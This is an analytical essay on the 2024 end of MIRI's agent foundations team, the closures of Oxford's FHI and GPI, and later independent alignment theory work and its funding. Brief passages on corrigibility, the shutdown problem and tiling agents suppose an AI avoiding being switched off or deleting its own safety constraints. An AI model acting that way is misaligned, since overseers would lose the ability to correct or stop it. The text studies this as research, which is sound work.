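These numbers alone don't show that agent foundations was too slow. Logical induction took a little over three years, so nine years would leave time for two or three more projects of that length. To conclude that the work would come too late, the leaders must have believed that the remaining theory would take far longer than nine years, or that AGI would arrive sooner than their typical colleague expected. One reader commented on the update that foundational research could still succeed within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and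 that many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

Another footnote gives a more radical reason. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave the problem to the resulting smarter people. Others at MIRI had more hope for research. But if the agent foundations team's two sponsors doubted that any present-day humans should attempt the problem, a longer timeline would not have restored much of their confidence.

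The update also contains a dissent signed "Lisa". This is presumably Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI thanks for her thoughts on the post and whom an April 2024 newsletter by Harlan Stewart names as manager of the research programme. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to regulation in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted to hire more people for experimental work. She expected more from persuading company decision-makers and building agreement among scientists than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

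Thiergart wanted research to move towards work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, rather than have the agent foundations team continue as it was. She suggested drawing on the team's experience to build theoretical frameworks for this work. Much of her proposal went ahead in another form in April, when Stewart announced a new technical governance team. It began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and was meant to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year.

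### The separation

In January MIRI wrote that it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team, and in April Stewart wrote that it was still supporting various technical programmes. By June, after months of internal discussion, it had decided to part with the best known of these, agent foundations. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. The newsletter describes the team as "parting ways" with MIRI, while Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" it. He said he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

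MIRI said its senior leaders had considered several alternatives, including giving the team a different focus. They also considered making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, like AI Impacts, with donations MIRI could spend only on the team. In the newsletter, MIRI gave no reason for rejecting either option, beyond saying that parting ways made the most sense.

One reader publicly said the second rejection was hard to understand. MIRI was now campaigning for a pause in AI development, and the reader argued that a pause is useful because people can do something with the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI would not at least host research on the problems they would need to solve during it. Even if smarter humans were to finish the job, the reader added, they would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

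Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects whether or not they would need a pause to be useful. But its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, although he thought the world was better off with the research than without it.

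The newsletter attributes the decision to a shortage of time, which a long pause would fix. Bensinger described a lack of confidence in this line of research even if MIRI got the pause it wanted. His account fits the rest of the record better. It explains why the leaders turned down an arrangement that would have left the fundraising to others, and it agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky's views on the limits of present-day researchers. The newsletter's account can be defended on the grounds that MIRI thought a pause was unlikely, so research that needed one to succeed had little expected value. But that argument is mainly about how much of its own money MIRI should have spent, and is a weaker reason for declining to administer someone else's.

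Some of the team's supporters preferred that it separate from MIRI completely. One drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the researchers, because he had come to think they would do better in their own organisation, where they could set their agenda and control their budget, than in one that had little hope for their work. Another reader pointed out that a separate group could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics, and that MIRI could campaign more boldly without affecting the researchers. These are good arguments for independence, but fiscal sponsorship would have given the researchers much of that independence and spared them the work of finding a new legal home.

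### Could MIRI have afforded the team?

MIRI was not short of money. It ran its last formal fundraiser of the period in 2019. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as good, after receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others that year. The large cryptocurrency gifts followed in 2021. Early in 2024, MIRI planned another fundraiser for the end of the year, but it called this off because it expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

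These figures also make it unlikely that outside funders forced the decision. The privacy policy had made MIRI's work harder for donors to judge, as Soares predicted, but enough of them gave anyway that MIRI didn't have to make a formal appeal for donations for five years. It ended the team during that time. Short grants and funders' impatience may have shaped what happened to the researchers afterwards, but there is little sign that either influenced the decision.

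Money could still have had some influence on the decision. MIRI aims to hold at least two years of reserves, and around the time of the decision in 2024, it expected to fall below that level by December. Lower costs and a rising stock market prevented this. Stephen McAleese's headcount puts the team at 10 full-time researchers, who would cost about $2.4 million a year at the salary and overheads he assumed for similar organisations. Adding that to the $6.5 million to $7 million that MIRI planned to spend in 2025 would have reduced its reserves from more than two years to about 1.7 or 1.8. A team half that size would have left them at almost exactly two years.

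Keeping the team would probably have meant smaller reserves or slower hiring in communications, at a time when MIRI didn't know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for advocacy. The leaders may have weighed this trade-off, but they didn't mention it in June. If cost had been their main objection, the fiscal sponsorship they turned down would have answered it, because it would have relied on money that donors gave for the team alone.

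### MIRI's position since the split

At the end of 2024 MIRI wrote that its own research and the field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supported some alignment work, but believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend research on the most advanced AI. It planned to hire more communications specialists and governance researchers in 2025. That year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for this view.

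MIRI's staff have not disowned the earlier research. In 2025 a potential donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, an employee speaking for himself, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He called a later, many-person research push the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020 and 2021, but the description fits the programme that MIRI began in 2017 and wrote off in December 2020. He also said that MIRI projects have a chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. By June 2024 the two people at MIRI who had sponsored agent foundations no longer wanted to.

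## Why did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute close?

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, although its researchers wanted to continue and it had money it couldn't spend. By contrast, MIRI's leaders ended their agent foundations team because they had lost hope in its research. Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. The smaller Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed fifteen months after FHI, and nobody seems to have published a reason.

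Most of the evidence on FHI comes from people who worked there. Sandberg, who had been at FHI since 2006, warns in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, relies mainly on interviews with former staff. It appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's most important funder. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had already issued about the closure.

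### From three researchers to forty

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 to study the biggest questions about humanity's future, including what could end it. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, funded its first three years with a small part of his gift of more than £70 million to Oxford. FHI then had three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates had to make sense to them too.

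The Future of Humanity Institute did well early on by the usual academic measures, producing 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. But its first major project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, and staff had to fit the questions that interested them most around it. Martin's school at Oxford gave £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or about £200,000 a year. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers could all fail together because they relied on the same catastrophe models.

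Sandberg quotes a forum post by a member of the institute, who wrote that the staff then had to chase academic grants because they lacked unrestricted money. The grants led them into less relevant work, which private donors might see as a reason not to give.

FHI's fortunes improved after Bostrom published the bestseller *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book grew out of a chapter on AI in a work he began in 2009 about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty.

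Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and expected £1 million of it to go towards building up the institute's unrestricted reserves, which were then only about £327,000. In 2018 Open Philanthropy announced awards of up to £13.3 million over three years (£13.4 million on one of its pages). The donation behind these awards was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

Sandberg describes this money as unrestricted, and it was less restricted than the European Union grant, but it came with a condition that later mattered a great deal. When Open Philanthropy announced the awards, it had committed $12.25 million, roughly 70% of the maximum at about $1.30 to the pound, and would pay the rest only if FHI succeeded in hiring. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the largest parts of the awards as a training programme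 for young researchers and the recruitment and retention of biosecurity and AI governance staff. FHI could not hire anyone without the faculty's administrators, so part of the money depended on them.

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. Its largest team was the Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded in 2017. Its Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme supported doctoral students across the university.

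### The hiring freeze

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money and hiring. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and attributes it to the university, but neither he nor Sandberg could give an official reason for it. Ough says FHI was occasionally able to negotiate a partial relaxation of the freeze. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3.1 million for the institute's research scholars. Good Ventures recorded that the grant was to last two years and go through the university, so Oxford was still accepting at least some gifts on FHI's behalf.

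Researchers left FHI, and it could not replace them. In 2021 its largest team, which worked on governance, became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions and went on to great success. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Some of that decline was due to the governance team continuing its work elsewhere, but Sandberg also describes the loss of senior researchers and most of the junior ones.

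FHI left a large part of the 2018 award unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and the freeze that followed. Slow hiring was probably responsible for much of the unspent money, since the award ran for three years from July 2018 and FHI had more than two of those years to recruit before the freeze began.

The administration could also be slow in other ways. FHI's staff invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get access to one small grant after both the donor and the university had approved it. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19. Donors offered money to extend the forecasts worldwide, but accepting it proved too difficult, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers. The extension never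 happened. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy, which was a serious problem because it also wanted computer scientists and mathematicians.

### Who was to blame?

Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the university had designed the freeze and other measures to throttle FHI's work, though this was their own inference about its motives. Several said that relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

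FHI's people also criticise themselves. Sandberg lists three failures:

- The institute did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty.
- It made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people there would take them.
- It kept an informal structure that no longer suited its size.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough gives small examples. The university criticized staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges.

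In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some of the institute's allies, and someone passed it on to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back administratively by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was badly received.

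Much of the friction between FHI and the faculty came from a disagreement about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty prized peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI prized "cool ideas that could improve the world". They also hired differently. Bostrom said the faculty would replace a teacher of ancient philosophy who retired after forty years with another one, whereas FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed. Ough thinks the gap widened as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. Its staff had wished for such money in the early years, and it reduced their need to do work the faculty valued.

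Oxford explained the closure of FHI briefly, saying that it had made the decision after one of its regular considerations of the best structures for its research. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field", which it thought researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue. Bostrom gave a more specific reason, which Oxford has not contradicted. He said the university had told him that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI.

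Bostrom's account is consistent with what Sandberg says about the faculty's limited capacity, and the two sides mostly disagree about who was responsible for the burden. It is less clear why money could not have eased that burden. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses, to be paid through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. But outside money can only pay for staff to prepare the paperwork. Faculty members still had to approve it and answer for the results, and they may have decided that this took too much of their time.

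### The controversies around the institute

Much of the press coverage concerned Bostrom. In January 2023 he learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur in describing how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology repudiating it. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology. Critics such as Émile Torres argued that the email and the apology supported their view that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the school of thought that gives moral priority to protecting the long-run future.

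The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff who asked the university about the institute's future got no answer, because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. When the institute closed, Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, headlined its report *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. In the same report, Bostrom attributed the closure to the faculty's administration and a "pressure to conform".

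FHI had also moved in 2021 to a building it shared with charities from the effective altruism movement. In the summer of 2022 some of its staff travelled repeatedly to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was planning large donations for work on the long-term future. FTX collapsed that autumn, and the fraud there damaged the reputations of people who had been close to him.

None of this can explain the freeze, which began two years before FTX failed and more than two years before the email became public. It could still have influenced the final decision. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. The investigation had ended in Bostrom's favour a few months earlier. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had played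 any part and the university told him it had not. FHI mostly employed people on contracts of two or three years, so the faculty could close it by letting those contracts run out.

FHI might have closed even if any one of the causes had been absent. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, called its death "overdetermined" in a farewell speech. The freeze alone would probably have emptied the institute in a few more years.

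The university has not explained the reasons for the 2020 freeze, its terms, or who made the final decision. There is no public figure for the unspent part of the 2018 award, or public account of where that money went. Staff also learned little. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who had come to tell him to return his computer.

Leaving Oxford might have saved the institute. In its last years the senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of the university's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and becoming independent. They were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford, and none of the other plans went ahead. Staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence beyond the suspicion. Bostrom now wishes he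 had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. The governance team left and survived, but governments and companies were then becoming much more interested in its subject. A team of theorists might have found it harder to raise money without the university's name.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Its research on how to do the most good drew on philosophy and economics, and later also on psychology. GPI said it prioritized projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce. It also wanted other academics to take up its questions, so it planned from the beginning to publish in their journals.

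Two private donors pledged £2 million to the Global Priorities Institute at the start, according to its encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement. All other known funding came from Open Philanthropy, in the awards below.

| Award | Amount | Length or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3.1 million | Five years, for early-career researchers |
| April 2020 | $3.3 million | More early-career researchers in philosophy or economics |
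| June 2021 | $3.3 million | Four years, general support |
| August 2022 | $2.3 million | Two years, general support |
| February 2023 | $2.5 million | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3.1 million | Operating costs (two grants) |

The total is about $17.6 million, almost exactly what FHI would have received from its 2018 award if Open Philanthropy had paid it in full. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes GPI's first grant as money to hire three early-career researchers without tenure.

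The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists about 165 publications, including five books. The list includes work by affiliates and by outside scholars who used GPI's working paper series, so it overstates what the staff wrote. Staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, while affiliates wrote the economics papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. GPI also held 20 academic workshops and ran a programme for aspiring economists, whose alumni went on to institutions including MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

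The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its history page gives the date and says interested researchers will continue many threads of its work, but it does not explain the closure. Its directors, the university and its funders do not appear to have explained it elsewhere.

GPI may have closed because its funding ran out. Its 2021 grant was for four years, so it would have ended at about the time GPI closed, and the awards of October 2023 seem to have been the last from Open Philanthropy. An institute that paid its researchers from grants would have had to close if nobody renewed them. But other explanations fit the record equally well. The last known director, the economist Eva Vivalt, was on leave from the University of Toronto, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, and GPI may have struggled to find a successor.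 The university may also have wanted to stop hosting it, as it had with FHI. Choosing between these explanations would require a statement from someone involved.

In a footnote, Ough presents GPI as a comparable institute that survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". He does not mention its closure. GPI closed fifteen months after FHI, having lasted seven and a half years compared with FHI's eighteen and a half. This suggests that publishing more in good journals, as GPI did, might not have kept FHI open. GPI's publications may well have spared it a hiring freeze, since there is no report of one, but they did not give it a permanent income.

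By contrast, a larger donation would not have helped FHI, because the faculty already held more money for the institute than it would let the institute spend. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, had not lost patience with either group. It gave FHI $3.1 million after the freeze had begun, and its 2023 awards to GPI came to $5.6 million, more than in any earlier year.

### How much of the work was alignment research?

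Most of FHI's research was not about alignment. Sandberg's report covers sixteen research topics, from pandemics to extraterrestrial life, and only one of them is AI risk and alignment. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong had already written an FHI report in 2010 on "utility indifference", his approach to the off-switch problem. In 2015 he and three MIRI researchers, including Soares and Yudkowsky, published a paper on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

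Other conceptual work came from outside the technical team. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would behave in similar, dangerous ways. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in 2019 that many separate AI services could supply most of the benefits of superintelligence without a single system that pursues its own goals.

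Some of FHI's safety research was experimental. William Saunders, Owain Evans and two colleagues studied how a person could block a learning system's dangerous actions during training. Evans and two research scholars later helped build a widely used test of whether language models answer truthfully. Jan Leike, who worked at FHI for a time, went on to help develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

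Sandberg gives no headcount for any of this. Stephen McAleese's constant figure of 10 full-time technical safety researchers at FHI would be a quarter of the institute's peak staff, and it is hard to reconcile with the shrinking after 2020. If only five were left by 2023, the broad count of conceptual researchers that year would be 53 instead of 58, and the fall by 2025 would be 10 instead of 15. Some of FHI's share of the decline would then date from the freeze.

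Alignment was an even smaller part of GPI's work. Four of its roughly 165 listed works are about the shutdown problem, also called the off-switch problem, which Armstrong had worked on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explained the problem to decision theorists in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 and proposed a solution in which the agent's preferences are deliberately incomplete. The agent prefers some outcomes to others when both take the same amount of time, but has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to avoid being switched off. Thornley and four co-authors then trained simple agents to behave this way, and in 2025 he wrote another paper on the theory.

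About eight more of the listed works examine arguments that alignment researchers use. Adam Bales asked whether the risk of being exploited would lead an advanced AI to have consistent preferences. David Thorstad criticised a set of theorems that some researchers cite as evidence that capable systems will tend to seek power. On a generous count that includes these works, alignment made up about 7% of GPI's list. Thornley is the only staff member who wrote or co-wrote any of the four shutdown papers, so in its last years GPI probably contributed about one full-time researcher to the problem.

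## Where has the work been done since 2024?

MIRI announced that the agent foundations researchers leaving at the end of June 2024 would continue as independent researchers, and they did not move to a new employer together. Abram Demski has published the fullest account of what working independently involved.

### Abram Demski's search for money

Demski had no funding when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, about a month after losing his job. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same research. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pledge a monthly sum, hoping to avoid repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his top rate to earn a salary, and others urged him to add much higher rates.

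Patreon eventually brought Demski about $2,000 a month, a sixth of what he needed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025), his funding request on the donation platform Manifund, listed a budget of $144,000 a year, made up of $124,800 in salary, at 60% of the hourly rate he thought he could get elsewhere, and $19,200 for health insurance for himself and a dependant. His office took up half of his bedroom.

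In the summer of 2024, Demski had also applied to two funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him a preliminary grant of $10,000 but turned down the full application. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he drafted his funding request, which he meant to post that December. Even if the fund approved his application, the grant might not have covered his budget. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps*, the fund estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years, or $100,000 per person per year, which Demski thought he could live on with some compromises.

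Before he could post the request, he found a private donor willing to give about $100,000. It took around six months and some lawyers' fees to work out how to transfer the money without tax problems, and they ended up using Manifund. So he was arranging the transfer about a year after he lost his job.

Demski's finances have improved since then. In January 2026 he reported in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he had raised money for 2025 and 2026, had savings beyond that, and was starting to raise money for 2027.

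### What he is working on

Demski works mainly on the tiling agents problem, which was one of the central topics of MIRI's agent foundations programme. It concerns agents that can rewrite themselves or build successors. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both the agent and its successor have them, they guarantee that no change the agent chooses to make will remove them. Safety constraints should tile, because if a system would delete its constraints given the chance, its designers have to make sure it never gets one.

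Demski sees this as a question about trust, because an agent that trusts its future self has no reason to restrict that self's choices. The same mathematics might show when people can justifiably trust an AI and when an AI would not interfere with human decisions, which is the issue underlying the off-switch problem.

An agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory picks the best overall policy in advance instead of reconsidering after each observation. There is a proof that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, but it assumes the agent can work out exactly what its future self will do in every situation, which makes trusting that future self trivial. A useful theorem would have to cover the kind of trust people have in a chess program, which they expect to win even though they can't predict its moves, because they understand its goal.

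A theorem of this kind needs an account of how an agent reasons about computations it can't finish, and logical induction supplies one. Sam Eisenstat, another former member of the MIRI team, has proved a limited tiling result for a decision theory built on logical induction. In late 2024 Demski believed he was close to combining logical uncertainty with updateless decision theory, after unpublished work with Martín Soto that summer. Demski also has a model for the version of the problem in which the agent updates on what it learns. According to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, the model uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

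The two papers Demski has reported since are smaller steps. The first, written with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, *Communication & Trust*, any action can have some probability of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

Demski mentored Hsia, Rapoport and two others in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme, and the group has continued to meet weekly. Apart from his students, he knew of nobody from the earlier tiling research who was still working on it. He gave a 75% chance that he would spend at least 60% of the funded year on tiling, and the same chance that he would spend at least 30% of it on ideas for language models.

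### Garrabrant, Eisenstat and a theory of concepts

Scott Garrabrant doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of his finances, but the *Natural abstractions* page of the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of the field, lists a paper on factored space models that he wrote with Eisenstat and four others. The paper concerns how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, for example how a statement about a gas's pressure relates to statements about its molecules.

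Eisenstat also wrote *Condensation: a theory of concepts*. According to *Elementary Condensation*, an introduction for non-specialists, the theory's main claim is that there is roughly a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. This matters for alignment because people can check or redirect an AI's goals only if they can find concepts inside it that correspond to their own.

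Demski's *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's theory, notes that the theory's aims and methods closely resemble those of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who was never part of the MIRI team. Wentworth's natural abstractions programme looks for concepts that very different minds would all arrive at. He and David Lorell have worked on "natural latents", hidden variables that stay the same when an agent changes its way of describing the world. A definition of "safe" that depends on one way of describing the world could become meaningless if an AI adopted another. By January 2026, Demski placed most of his hope for a formal account of agency and corrigibility in Eisenstat's theory.

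The theory of concepts is therefore the clearest case of agent foundations work that has advanced since the team broke up, and researchers from two backgrounds now work on it. The group is still small, though. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety names four people and estimates 1 to 10 full-time researchers.

Some people who left other MIRI teams also stayed interested in these questions. Jeremy Gillen, for example, describes his current research as "vaguely agent foundations".

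### An umbrella for individuals

The supporter who had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision spent the next few weeks looking for a fiscal sponsor for the researchers and advising them on forming an organisation. He expected the sponsorship to work out for most of them, but they had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. Another participant in the discussion thought it would be a mistake to press them for a shared agenda unless their research led to one, and that they should start with an umbrella organisation that hosted individual researchers and made collaboration easy. The supporter mostly agreed, and both wanted the administrative side to be properly organised.

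They set up an umbrella organisation called the Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE. It could help people with no employer, because some funders only take applications from organisations. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, for example, had to be incorporated, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. An umbrella with a charity behind it can also receive donations and pay them out as salaries. That might have saved Demski his six months with the lawyers.

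AFFINE has no money of its own and has to ask the same funders who turned down the individuals. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists AFFINE among the recipients recommended for Jaan Tallinn's money. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) puts the fund's total allocation that year at $34.33 million, about $29 million of it for AI. People involved reported afterwards that the researchers were still mostly applying for money individually, and they invited anyone willing to build a more structured organisation to join.

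An umbrella also can't provide everything a shared employer gives a team. Nobody in it has the job of choosing problems or telling a colleague that an approach has failed, and the members need not live in the same city. Demski's affiliation shows how loose the arrangement can be. His MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, calls him a research scientist at AFFINE, while elsewhere MATS lists him as independent. Both are probably accurate, since AFFINE gives him an affiliation and he has raised his own money.

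### AFFINE becomes a school

In 2026 AFFINE put most of its effort into training newcomers. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), it asked for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau, and up to $1,616,120 to support about ten of the participants for a further eleven months. A private funder had paid for the seminar by February, but the longer fellowship was still only a plan after the seminar ended.

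AFFINE's organisers wanted participants to understand the known difficulties of alignment. In their call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, they said they did not expect promising new research even within the fellowship's full year. Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, objected that the plan mostly amounted to reading the literature. When he had tried to teach people alignment research, they escaped into studying linear algebra or other people's papers, where the path is clear, because the actual problem often offers no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who was running the programme, replied that learners first need to know which lines of thought have failed and why. He also planned to teach the skills Mayer described, though he expected most people not to acquire them.

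Thirty people attended from late April to late May. Demski lectured remotely, and Vanessa Kosoy and Jan Kulveit were also among the mentors. AFFINE found that participants did not at first believe that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers solved this by telling them outright to do theory they couldn't expect to finish in a month. A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the problem at 8.6 out of 10. The ratings come from people who chose to attend, and it would take years to find out whether any of them will become productive theorists.

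Three AFFINE organisers asked for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar, scheduled for January. AFFINE received one donation of $10,000 for this. Its long-term aim is a hub that could support several research organisations, and it was discussing a collaboration with the organisers of PIBBSS, an older fellowship programme. For now AFFINE offers experienced researchers some teaching and company, but not a long-term salary.

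### Groups with other questions

Of the surviving programmes, Kosoy's learning-theoretic one is closest to MIRI's original ambition. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people would want, and that defines what it means for two such agents to be aligned. The theory is meant to yield formal requirements for a training method that produces an aligned system, but the work is still theoretical.

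Most of the better-established groups, including the Alignment Research Center's theory team, Timaeus and Simplex, study neural networks. They use serious mathematics and may need years to succeed, but they can compare their theories with existing networks, a kind of test that was not available for logical induction.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports theory of this kind. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists the Alignment Research Center among the groups it recommended to other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* suggests two levels of extra funding for Timaeus, $100,000 and $450,000. These are recommendations for additional money, so they don't show how long either group can count on funding.

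Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, has supported both kinds of theory. In 2024 its fellowship paired Bagiński with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the MIRI researchers behind logical induction, and Demski has also been a mentor there. Its own research includes Ari Brill's mathematical and experimental models of how AI systems develop internal representations of the world. The Iliad conferences, where Demski published both of his trust papers, give theorists a place to meet and present work, but researchers have to find their salaries elsewhere.

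Governments have mainly funded research on trained or engineered systems. In the learning theory part of its Alignment Project, the British government's AISI wants to know why a model that does well in training can act unsafely later, for instance because it meets unfamiliar inputs or because the reward signal was wrong. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, which, like the Open Agency Architecture, aims for formal proofs about an AI's actions in a modelled world. *Theoretical Foundations*, a page on an unofficial wiki, gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Like agent foundations research, the programme seeks proofs, but they are about particular systems that engineers build, and it doesn't aim for a general theory of agents.

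### The questions without an institution

Arb Research sorted the research programmes of 2025 by which classic alignment problems they address. It found 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 on corrigibility. A programme can be one person or a large team, so these numbers don't measure effort, but they suggest that work on corrigibility has continued on a smaller scale.

Research on tiling is in a weaker position. None of the groups above focuses mainly on it, and it depends on Demski, his students and his future funding. Logical induction left open the closely related question of how a program should reason about actions it will not take, and no institution is devoted to that either.

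Demski also plans to work on questions he has barely begun, such as how an AI could serve several people whose values conflict. Andrew Critch proved a result about systems that serve several people efficiently, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. But an efficient outcome can still be a disaster for one of them. Critch also assumed that everyone involved, including the AI, describes the world in the same terms. Demski called his own ideas for dropping that assumption "rather murky and speculative", and they would probably need several people working on them for years.

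## Do short grants put researchers off long projects?

Since MIRI's agent foundations team broke up, its former members have lived mostly on grants and donations. A long project will not be finished when a grant ends, so the researcher applies for more money, and the funder looks at what the last grant produced. If all it produced was an abandoned proposal and a better question, the funder may refuse. A researcher who expects this has a reason to choose a project that can be finished within the grant, even if a longer one seems more important.

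An example with assumed numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a project takes four years and produces no results until the end, and the funder renews grants without results 70% of the time. With one-year grants the project needs three renewals, so its chance of being funded to the end is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With two-year grants it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 70%.

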